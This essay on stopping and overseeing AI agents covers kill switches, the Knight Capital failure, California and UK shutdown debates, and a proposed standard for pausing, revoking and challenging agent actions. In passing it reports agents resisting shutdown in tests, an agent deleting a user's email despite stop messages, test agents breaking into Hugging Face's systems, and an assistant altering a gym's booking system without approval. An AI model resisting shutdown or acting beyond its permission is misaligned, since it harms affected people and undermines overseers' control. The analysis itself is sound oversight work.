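Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The act does not define a safe state, set a maximum stopping time, or require the stop control to undo anything.

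The button is for the overseer, so a rejected applicant could not use it to stop a hiring agent. The requirement also won't apply to hiring and the other listed fields until December 2027. It does not cover the travel agent because travel is not one of those fields.

### How much damage an agent does before it stops

The number of harmful actions an agent takes before a halt is

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

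where r is the number of harmful actions per minute, t₁ is the time someone takes to detect the problem, t₂ is the time they take to decide to stop the agent, and t₃ is the time the stop takes to work.

Suppose an agent wrongly cancels four bookings a minute. The start-up notices after 30 minutes, a manager takes 10 minutes to decide to stop it, and the airline keeps accepting the agent's token for another 15. Over those 55 minutes, the agent cancels 220 bookings. If each mistake does $300 of harm, the total is $66,000.

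| Change | Detect | Decide | Take effect | Wrong cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 10 min | 15 min | 220 |
| Staff can stop the agent without a manager | 30 min | 1 min | 15 min | 184 |
| The airline checks every request for revocation | 30 min | 10 min | 0 min | 160 |
| An automatic alert | 2 min | 10 min | 15 min | 108 |
| All three | 2 min | 1 min | 0 min | 12 |
| Only a limit of one cancellation a minute | 30 min | 10 min | 15 min | 55 |

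The speed limit is the most effective single change here, and it works even if nobody is watching. But it also slows down correct cancellations.

Another option is an automatic pause. If the harness stopped the agent after ten cancellations in any ten minutes, this fault would trigger the pause within three minutes. But a storm could trigger it too, just when thousands of clients needed to change their flights. The start-up could have the harness pause only cancellations, let the agent keep finding new seats, and call an employee.

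A fast stop button is of little use if nobody knows there is a problem. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) repeats a second-hand account of a system of four AI agents, two of which sent each other messages in a loop for 11 days. Every automatic health check showed the system working normally, and the company noticed only when it got a bill for $47,000. At the reported cost, about $3 a minute, a spending limit of $500 would have ended the loop in under three hours.

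Hemingway also tested such limits on a simulated agent that would otherwise call a paid tool five times a second forever. A cap of 50 steps stopped it after about ten seconds, without human intervention.

### Knight Capital and the trading rule

Long before companies used AI agents, financial firms lost money because they could not stop their software quickly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how, on August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges.

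Knight had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which no longer counted how much of an order it had already filled. When 212 customer orders reached this server, it kept buying and selling without limit. The software made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

Knight could have caught the fault earlier. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders.

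Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to those servers. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A company that runs agents also needs a clear rule, which should be to stop the agent before looking for the cause.

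Disconnecting would not have undone the trades. When the orders stopped, Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion in shares without owning them. Other investors had also traded at prices that Knight's orders had moved, and some gained while others lost.

Since January 2018, the EU has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality". Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it uses. It must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds. A companion regulation requires markets to be able to cancel a firm's orders, for example if the firm is technically unable to do so.

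This is a useful precedent for agents because it shows that a legislature can require private companies to build a stop control that does not depend on the company whose software has failed. An airline could likewise have a control that refuses every request from a start-up's agents. The rule covers only unfilled orders and does not require a stop to undo completed trades.

Copying the rule would be harder outside finance. Stock exchanges are few and closely regulated, and they know their members. An agent may use hundreds of websites in a week, and many of their operators cannot tell that the user is an agent.

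### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Meta researcher Summer Yue saw her OpenClaw agent mistakenly deleting her email and decided at once to stop it, but she could not do so from her phone. She wrote on X that she had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent.

Yue's messages telling the agent to stop reached only the model, and a working stop control has to bypass the model. The simplest one is a flag stored outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it. The harness checks the flag before every action. If she had been able to set such a flag from her phone, the harness would have refused the next deletion.

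The flag has weaknesses too. In Hemingway's first example, the agent keeps running if the flag is missing, so a lost connection could disable the switch. This contradicts Hemingway's general advice that the system should fail closed, meaning the agent stops when it cannot read the flag. The flag also works only between actions. If one command deletes 4,000 emails, the next check comes too late, so the harness should limit how much a single command can do.

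Yue could instead have revoked the agent's access at the email service. This works even if the computer at home is out of reach, though not always immediately. Many email services also keep deleted messages for about 30 days, so the user can restore them unless the agent empties the bin.

One person's account doesn't show how often such failures occur. But Yue's job was AI safety and she was watching the screen, so most users would probably have done worse.

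### The Berkeley profile and its critic

Company policies on stopping agents have begun to draw on published guidance. In February 2026, the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity released its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile extends a voluntary NIST framework. As Speeki's *The loss of control problem* explains, that framework already calls for ways to override or deactivate AI systems that do not perform as intended.

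The profile adds three recommendations for agents:

- an automatic shutdown when the agent crosses a risk threshold;
- a manual shutdown as a last resort;
- safeguards that prevent the agent from getting around either one.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the last recommendation is more than a formality.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* objects that the profile treats shutdown as a single event affecting a single agent. An agent may already have passed tasks and credentials to others, and "killing the parent does not recall the children". Suppose the travel agent gives a hotel company's agent a token that lasts two hours, and the start-up shuts the travel agent down at 10:00. The hotel's agent could keep making bookings until noon.

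The post proposes a set of connected controls instead. Limits on speed and spending would contain damage early. A kill switch would save the agent's state and write a log that nobody can alter. The company would then isolate the agent and reverse its changes. Further controls would stop bad instructions from spreading to other agents.

The objection about sub-agents is right, so a company should keep a list of every permission its agent has passed on and make each one expire when the agent's own permission ends. A company cannot shut down another company's agent, but it can take back the access it granted and ask the other company to confirm that the work has stopped.

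The post is less convincing when it argues that agents do not work in steps at which a person could intervene, because a harness can pause any tool call, as Claude Code does when it asks for permission. The author is also promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls, and the post includes no test showing that they work better than Berkeley's.

### A switch for one company and a switch for a model

The deployer's switch stops the agents that one company runs. The start-up can use it within seconds, and only its own clients lose the service. Governments have mostly been debating a different switch, which would shut down a frontier model (one of the most capable models in existence).

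The two are not substitutes. If the model's developer withdrew it, the start-up could connect another company's model to the same harness, and the new model would have the same access to strangers' bookings. Every hospital, shop and school that relied on the withdrawn model would also lose it.

A switch for a frontier model makes sense when the model is dangerous wherever it runs. This concern became pressing in 2026, after AI agents were involved in cyberattacks on governments, banks and companies. In one case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

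In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI safety. It asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names the panel's four members: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

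The state published the resulting recommendations on November 18. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself.

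Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the recommendations describe several layers of intervention, not a simple on-off switch. In the article, attorney Parag Amin compares the requirement to making businesses keep fire extinguishers. The comparison suits the duty to have a shutdown procedure but fits the state's power to order a shutdown less well, because an official would be turning off a service that people far outside California use.

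None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of frontier models to build in a means of shutdown, according to a California State Assembly document, but Newsom vetoed it. R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* recounts his argument that regulation should rest on evidence and that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions. The later incidents provide some of that evidence by showing that agents can escape a test environment, but they don't show that a government could shut them down in time.

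The British government took the opposite view. Members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems and protect national security (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Lord Clement-Jones argued that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect an out-of-control system, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel later backed the call for emergency powers in the House of Commons, according to hronika.info's *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (2026).

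On September 11, the Cabinet Office rejected a call for an AI "kill switch", replying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026). The government said that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable and argues that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI companies and control of the infrastructure they use (Monitor, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, 2026).

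Much of the difference comes from where AI companies are based. Some of the largest are in California, so the state can give orders to the people who control the models. Britain could mostly just block access at its own borders, which would not stop an attacker abroad. Neither government could recall a model that people had already downloaded.

The British argument is much weaker against a narrower power. A regulator would not need cooperation from abroad to order a British bank to stop its own malfunctioning agent. The argument also does not count against having a shutdown plan. If a model attacked British hospitals from servers in another country, officials would still want to know whom to call and what the developer could do.

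### Whether an affected party should be able to pause an agent

All these switches belong to a company or a government. A passenger whose seat an agent is about to cancel has none, although she may be the first to notice the problem. If the airline told her that a change was pending and let her pause it, she could prevent the loss before she needed to appeal.

Letting outsiders stop something has precedents. Anyone on an escalator can press the emergency button. Under American copyright law, a website that wants protection from liability must promptly remove material after a valid complaint from the copyright owner. The person who posted it can object, and the site then generally restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. People have used this procedure to suppress material they had no right to remove, even though they are liable for knowingly false complaints.

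People would abuse a pause on agents in the same way. A rival could halt a shop's sales agent on the busiest day of the year, or someone could repeatedly pause the assistant that a former partner relies on. Even an honest request can do harm if the agent provides something people need. An agent that schedules home-care visits may have made a mistake about one patient, but pausing it could leave 200 others without care that evening.

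The value of pausing work on request depends largely on how much each request stops. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask the start-up to hold a change to a booking, and 300 of the requests are justified. Each justified hold prevents a $200 loss, and each unjustified one delays a client's change at a cost of $10. The holds prevent $60,000 of losses a month and cause $7,000. They would be worthwhile even if only 5% of the requests were justified.

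Now suppose each request paused the whole agent for an hour, delaying 5,000 clients at a cost of $2 each. One request would cost $10,000, which a passenger's $200 loss could not justify.

An affected party should be able to pause what an agent is doing to her own booking, account or file, but not the agent itself. She would have to show a connection, for example by giving her booking reference. The hold should start automatically and last until an employee has looked at the case, because a hold that expired by itself would reward the company for ignoring it. Someone who made repeated false requests would lose the right to an automatic hold but could still complain.

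Some services should not stop even for one person. On many modern trains, the driver can override a passenger's emergency brake so that the train does not stop in a tunnel. If pausing an agent could interrupt someone's medicine, care or heating, an employee should respond to the request within minutes, and the service should keep running until then.

Requests from outsiders can also help a company detect a wider fault. If three unconnected passengers object to cancellations within ten minutes, the harness could pause all cancellations by the start-up's agents and call an employee. In the example of the agent that wrongly cancelled four bookings a minute, this would cut the time to detect the fault from 30 minutes to 10 or less. It would only work if the airline promptly told passengers that someone was changing their bookings.

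## What a shared engineering standard would contain

Before a passenger can put a change to her booking on hold, the airline's software and the start-up's software need the same way to identify the change and the same rules for what a hold does and how soon it begins. Today each pair of companies would have to work these out for itself.

A real case in August 2026 resembled the passenger's. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system without approval so its user could book classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A shared standard would give that customer a notice, a reference number and a way to get their place back.

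### Principles, management standards, protocols and tests

People use "standard" for four different things. Here is how each would treat the power to stop an agent:

- A principle states a goal, such as "people should be able to stop an AI agent".
- A management standard tells a company how to organise itself. It might require the start-up to appoint someone who can stop its agents, train that person and review the procedure every year.
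- A technical protocol defines the messages that software exchanges. The airline sends "pause" with a task number, and the start-up's harness confirms that it has paused the task.
- A conformance test checks whether a product follows the protocol. A tester sends "pause" during a trial run, and the harness fails if the agent changes another booking more than five seconds later.

Principles and management standards can be enough when one company controls everything. If a company's own agent damages its files, the person who notices can call the engineer who runs the agent. An airline cannot do this when the agents belong to hundreds of start-ups, and it cannot see whether the start-ups' managers follow their own procedures.

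A common protocol also saves work. Suppose 200 companies run AI travel agents and 50 airlines let those agents change bookings. If each pair agreed on its own messages, they would need up to 200 × 50 = 10,000 arrangements. With a common protocol, each company and each airline builds one connection, for a total of 250. An airline also has a reason to trust an unfamiliar start-up that has passed the conformance test.

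Management standards still matter, because a protocol can deliver a complaint perfectly to an inbox that nobody reads.

### What exists now

| Document or programme | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme to develop voluntary guidelines and support protocols | Launched February 17, 2026 |
| Guidance from six cybersecurity agencies | Security practices | Published May 1, 2026 |
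| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance for companies | Published January 22, 2026; updated May 20 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management standard | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification on controllability | Published in 2024 |
| European standards for the AI Act | Technical and management standards | Unfinished when the EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026 |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Protocol between a harness and its tools | Released in 2024 |
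| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Protocol between agents | Released in 2025 |

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims for the programme: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST will look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

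Much of NIST's later work concerns identity. In an August post, NIST points out that businesses may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

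Neither of NIST's descriptions of the initiative mentions people who want to challenge what an agent did. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) similarly complains that a NIST playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

The six agencies' guidance is more detailed. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued it with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), designers or operators, not the agent, decide when it needs human approval. People should be able to interrupt a task, audit it and reverse its effects. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. An agent that delegates authority should leave a record of each grant and its expiry.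 In July, a follow-up from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that companies should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions.

One of the guidance's examples shows why a log needs to record what was authorised as well as who acted. An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's broad access, and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. A reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing each payment with what someone had authorised.

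The agencies wrote their guidance mainly to protect organisations that build and run agents. They tell these organisations to assign responsibility for errors, but do not describe how an outsider could report one.

Singapore's framework addresses some of the same issues for companies in general. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the framework recommends telling some users what an agent can and cannot do and giving them a human contact. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May update added case studies and advice on agents from other companies, systems of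 several agents, and automation bias. A human contact for users would help the start-up's client but not the passenger, who is not a user.

Australia's government has gone further towards checkable criteria, with numbered requirements in its standard for government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* lists kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state among those requirements.

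ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, lets an auditor certify that a company has a system for managing AI. A more technical ISO/IEC document, TS 8200, covers controllability, including how an operator can observe a system's state and how control passes from the system to a person. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for standards to support the AI Act, including its human oversight requirement. Once the EU has officially published such a standard, the law presumes that a developer who follows it meets the matching requirements. All this work concerns control by the company's own staff, so it would not cover how an airline should forward a passenger's complaint.

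### Messages in MCP and A2A

MCP, which Anthropic released, connects a harness to tools and data. A2A, from Google, lets one agent give a task to another, including one at a different company. Both already have messages for two of the controls a standard needs.

In MCP, a tool can use a feature called elicitation to request information from the user, who can provide it, decline or dismiss the request. An attacker could use such a request to ask for a password, so the protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, as NIST notes. In A2A, an agent that needs an answer marks its task "input required" and waits.

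Each protocol also supports cancellation requests. MCP's cancellation message identifies the request to be cancelled and can give a reason, but the recipient may ignore the message if the work has finished or cannot be stopped. An A2A agent can reply that it cannot cancel the task. A company therefore cannot treat a cancellation request as proof that the agent has stopped.

The 2025 versions of these protocols have no standard messages for pausing a task and resuming it later, challenging a completed action, or reporting its repair. Even if they did, only the connected software could send them, so the airline would have to give the passenger a form and turn her answer into a message to the start-up.

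### What developers disclose

The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined public information about 30 prominent agents. It found no information for 135 of 240 safety entries (56%). Only four of the agents had their own formal safety and evaluation documents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

The AI Agent Index also found that people have little opportunity to intervene during a task when an agent operates a web browser. These agents are the most likely to change something at another company.

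The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% had responded by publication, and developers of four agents made substantive comments. Some controls that seem to be missing may therefore exist without public documentation. The index covers agents as they were in 2025, and many have changed since. But a customer choosing an agent, or an airline deciding whether to admit it, cannot rely on a control that only the developer can see. Published test results would help them more than a longer safety document.

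### A minimal specification

The specification below combines existing guidance and research with the controls that earlier examples required. No standards body has adopted it, and its time limits are starting points for a trial. It consists of a record of each action, a set of states, and messages that change those states.

Shi and DiFranzo propose that an action record link the original request to the permission, the policy, the tool call, the data it touched and any checks. A standard for disputes also needs the name of the responsible company and a way to repair the action. For the cancelled booking, the record could look like this:

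| Field | Entry | The record passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A-2291 | Both companies can find the action from this number alone |
| Responsible company | The start-up's legal name and complaints address | A test complaint to the address reaches an employee |
| Actor | The start-up's agent, acting for its client | The log distinguishes the agent's actions from the client's own |
| Authority | The client's permission to change booking K7Q2 | It leads back to someone with authority over the booking that changed |
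| Change | Booking M4T9 went from confirmed to cancelled on March 3 at 10:00 | It matches the airline's own system |
| Grounds | A file that listed M4T9 as the client's duplicate booking | A reviewer can open the version that the agent used |
| Approval | The client clicked "confirm" at 9:58 | The record includes what the client saw |
| Remedy | Restore the seat, or rebook the passenger and pay her costs | The company can do this for a test booking |

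This record fails the authority requirement because the client had no authority over M4T9. A reviewer can see that mistake without asking the agent to explain itself. The minimum record leaves out the model's reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision and may contain private information.

The actor field is necessary because many people share their passwords with agents. In a response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warns that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every log.

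Four of the states describe a task, but "contested" and "repaired" describe a single action, because the agent may still be working on other parts of the task when someone challenges that action.

| State | Meaning | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The agent may act within its permission | A request outside the permission fails |
| Waiting | The harness holds an action until someone answers | No answer means no action |
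| Paused | The agent takes no new actions but keeps its work | The harness checks the booking again before resuming |
| Revoked | The agent has lost its authority for the task | Credentials held by the agent and its sub-agents no longer work |
| Contested | Someone has challenged the action | Nobody can delete its record during the dispute |
| Repaired | The affected person has received the remedy | The airline's system shows a valid ticket, or the bank shows a payment |

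If a reviewer rejects the challenge, the record should give the reasons and say where the person can appeal next.

The messages connect the two companies and the passenger:

| Message | Who sends it to whom | Time limit | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for approval | The harness to someone with authority over the booking | Four hours, then the request lapses | The client cannot approve a change to a stranger's booking |
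| Pause | The client, the start-up or the airline to the harness | Five seconds | The agent starts no new action after that |
| Revocation | Whoever gave the permission to every service that accepts it | One minute | All those services refuse the agent |
| Notice | The airline to the person whose booking changed | Five minutes | A test customer receives the reference and a complaints link |
| Challenge | The affected person to the airline, which forwards it to the start-up | An automatic hold within one minute; an employee within four hours if harm is still preventable, otherwise 14 days | A tester without a start-up account can file one |
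| Repair report | The start-up and the airline to the affected person | 24 hours after the decision | The report matches the airline's system |

Revocation is probably the hardest message to implement, because an agent may use several protocols and hand work to other agents. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a shared layer that would enforce a revocation across those protocols. That layer would be a single point of failure, so each service should refuse an agent's changes if it cannot confirm that the agent's permission is still valid.

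A one-minute limit on revocation would be far too long for an agent that makes 1,000 changes a minute, so the standard should also cap the number of changes.

### The cancelled booking, from permission to repair

Suppose the start-up's file wrongly lists the passenger's booking as a duplicate of its client's, and the agent tries to cancel her booking on March 3, two days before she flies. The specification gives the companies seven chances to prevent or repair the mistake. Each step below assumes the earlier safeguards have not stopped it.

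1. **Permission.** The client's permission covers only K7Q2, so the airline refuses to cancel M4T9. Without this check, the start-up's master credential lets the request through.
2. **Approval.** The harness sees that the name on M4T9 is not the client's. It holds the cancellation and asks the passenger through the airline. If it asks the client instead, he sees a lower price and clicks "confirm".
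3. **Record.** The agent cancels the seat at 10:00, and both companies store the action under A-2291. Without a shared reference, the airline has a cancellation and the start-up has a completed task, but nobody can easily match them.
4. **Notice.** The airline emails the passenger at 10:02. Otherwise, she finds out at the airport.
5. **Challenge.** She replies at 10:20 that she did not request the change. The airline takes the seat off sale and blocks the agent from her return flight. Without a hold, the airline might resell the seat before anyone reads her message.
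6. **Review.** At 11:30 an employee compares the permission with the booking and finds that they do not match. If the employee sees only the agent's note about a duplicate, the passenger may lose.
7. **Repair.** The airline restores her original seat and fare at 11:40, and the start-up pays any cost. If nobody carries out the decision, she has won her appeal and still cannot fly.

The steps before the cancellation work differently from those after it. Either permission or approval can prevent the loss alone, but repair requires all five later steps. If a is the chance that permission fails to stop a mistake, b is the chance that approval then fails, and c is the chance that each later step works, the share of mistakes that end in an uncorrected loss is

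a × b × (1 − c⁵)

Suppose each step works 90% of the time. Of 10,000 attempts to cancel the wrong booking, 100 get past both preventive checks. The later steps repair about 59 of these, and the other 41 people suffer a loss. If the permission check is missing, 1,000 attempts get through and about 410 people suffer a loss. If notice is missing, none of the 100 people whose bookings the agent cancels get a timely repair, even if the other steps work as well as before.

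This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which may not be true. If the airline and the start-up rely on the same wrong file, permission and approval can fail together. The standard should therefore require the airline to check its own record of who controls a booking.

### Whether it is too early

Agents are changing quickly, so a standard written now could lock in a poor design. MCP had three further versions in the year after its release. The six agencies refer to the "immaturity of relevant standards" and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks until security practices and standards mature.

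This is a good reason not to standardise how models reason or how a harness is built, but a weaker reason not to standardise a reference number, a pause message or a complaint. An airline will need to know who cancelled a booking whatever model the start-up uses. Waiting also means that companies will build their own incompatible systems.

The time limits and the automatic hold are less certain. A few airlines and agent companies could test them for six months and measure how many requests are false, how quickly staff respond and how many people get their bookings back. The first version could then set fixed rules for the record and leave the time limits open to revision.

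### Whether companies will comply only on paper

A company can have a written appeals policy that its staff never follow. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that researchers distinguish between controls that a company has documented, controls that the researchers observe working, and controls that change the outcome. A certificate should require that a control change the outcome wherever a tester can measure this.

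For example, a tester could book a seat, have an approved agent cancel it, and check whether the notice arrives and whether challenging the cancellation restores the seat. If all 60 tests succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 5%. The tester should use ordinary accounts and run the tests unannounced, because a company that recognises a test can give it special treatment. Volkswagen did this with software that detected emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them.

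Testing can show that the start-up paused its agent in five seconds, but not that its reviews are fair, because a fair review requires judgment. An auditor would also need to check a sample of real disputes against the evidence.

### Whether large companies will write the rules

NIST describes its initiative as "industry-led", and large companies can afford to send people to every meeting. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advises institutions to take part early because they may be able to influence the standards before they affect procurement and supervision. This is sensible advice for its clients, but people like the gym customer will not be at the meetings to influence the standards themselves.

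Large companies are also building their own controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia's platform combines software limits on agents with optional hardware monitoring. If a standard required a feature that only one company's hardware provided, competitors would have to buy that hardware.

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between two of the main internet standards bodies than one might expect. Many other organisations work on different parts of the problem. This division of work makes it harder for one company to control everything, but it could also leave no group responsible for appeals, since a group working on identity can reasonably say that refunds are outside its remit.

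A standards body could pay consumer groups to take part and require their agreement on the rules for notice, challenges and repair. It should publish the specification and test software for free. A $100,000 certification is 10% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $1 million, but 0.001% for a company that earns $10 billion. A free automated test, with a full audit only for agents that make many consequential changes, would reduce this advantage for large companies.

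Large companies are already setting the rules through their products, as MCP and A2A show. A public process would at least let other people see and contest those rules. Large companies would still have influence under these measures, because their engineers know most about how agents work.

### Whether the records endanger privacy

An action record can reveal where someone is travelling, whom they work for and what they spend. A full log may also let an employer monitor every step its staff take with an agent. Only nine of the 63 artifacts in Shi and DiFranzo's audit dealt clearly with privacy and surveillance, so more logging could easily make these problems worse.

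Under the proposal, different people would see different views of the same record. The passenger would see only what happened to her booking, what authority the start-up claimed, who is responsible and how to get a remedy. An engineer might need the tool calls but not the passenger's passport number. An auditor would need the permission, the software version and any overrides.

Companies should also delete records. They could keep an ordinary record for six months, and longer only if someone challenges the action. If people challenged 2% of 100,000 actions, the company would keep 2,000 full records after six months and delete the other 98,000. The period would need to be longer where people are likely to discover the harm late, as with a change to a pension.

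Cryptography can reduce how much information companies share. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* explores zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the underlying information. An agent could prove to an airline that a registered company answers for it without disclosing anything about the client. But such a proof would not help in a later dispute if nobody had kept a record of the facts. Some loss of privacy is therefore unavoidable, and a standard should limit it to actions that change something for another person or are hard to reverse.

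### Procurement, insurance, liability and law

Buyers could require a standard before any legislature does. According to Pillsbury, NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence procurement and what regulators expect, especially in finance. A government or a bank could refuse to buy an agent that fails the pause and revocation tests.

Airlines have even more influence over AI travel agents because they control access to bookings. An airline could admit outside agents that pass the tests instead of banning them all, as United Airlines has done. It could also make repair a condition of access and require a deposit to back it.

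However, buyers mainly protect themselves. A bank has a strong interest in being able to stop an agent that is moving its money, but less interest in whether a stranger gets an answer within four hours. Procurement is therefore more likely to spread stop controls than appeals.

Insurers could charge lower premiums to companies that pass the tests. In the earlier example of an agent that wrongly cancelled bookings, faster detection and stopping reduced the harm from $66,000 to $3,600. If such a fault had a 20% chance each year, the expected annual loss would fall from $13,200 to $720, and an insurer could share that saving with the start-up. Insurers would first need reliable data on how often agents fail, which standard action records could provide.

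But an insurer saves money only on losses the start-up would have to pay for. If the passenger cannot hold the start-up liable, her loss does not affect the premium. A legislature could change this by creating a presumption that an agent acted without authority if the company cannot produce the record. The company could still prove otherwise with different evidence. This would extend the approach in *Moffatt*, where the tribunal held Air Canada's missing evidence against it.

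Courts could also treat compliance with the standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care. Compliance should not give complete immunity, because a start-up that passed its tests in January might have broken its revocation system by March.

Law is most important for people who have no contract with anyone involved. If a statute gave them a right to have an agent's action reconsidered, it could let companies comply by following the standard or by using any other method that passes the same tests. Legislators could then decide who has a right to notice, review and repair, and leave message formats to engineers.
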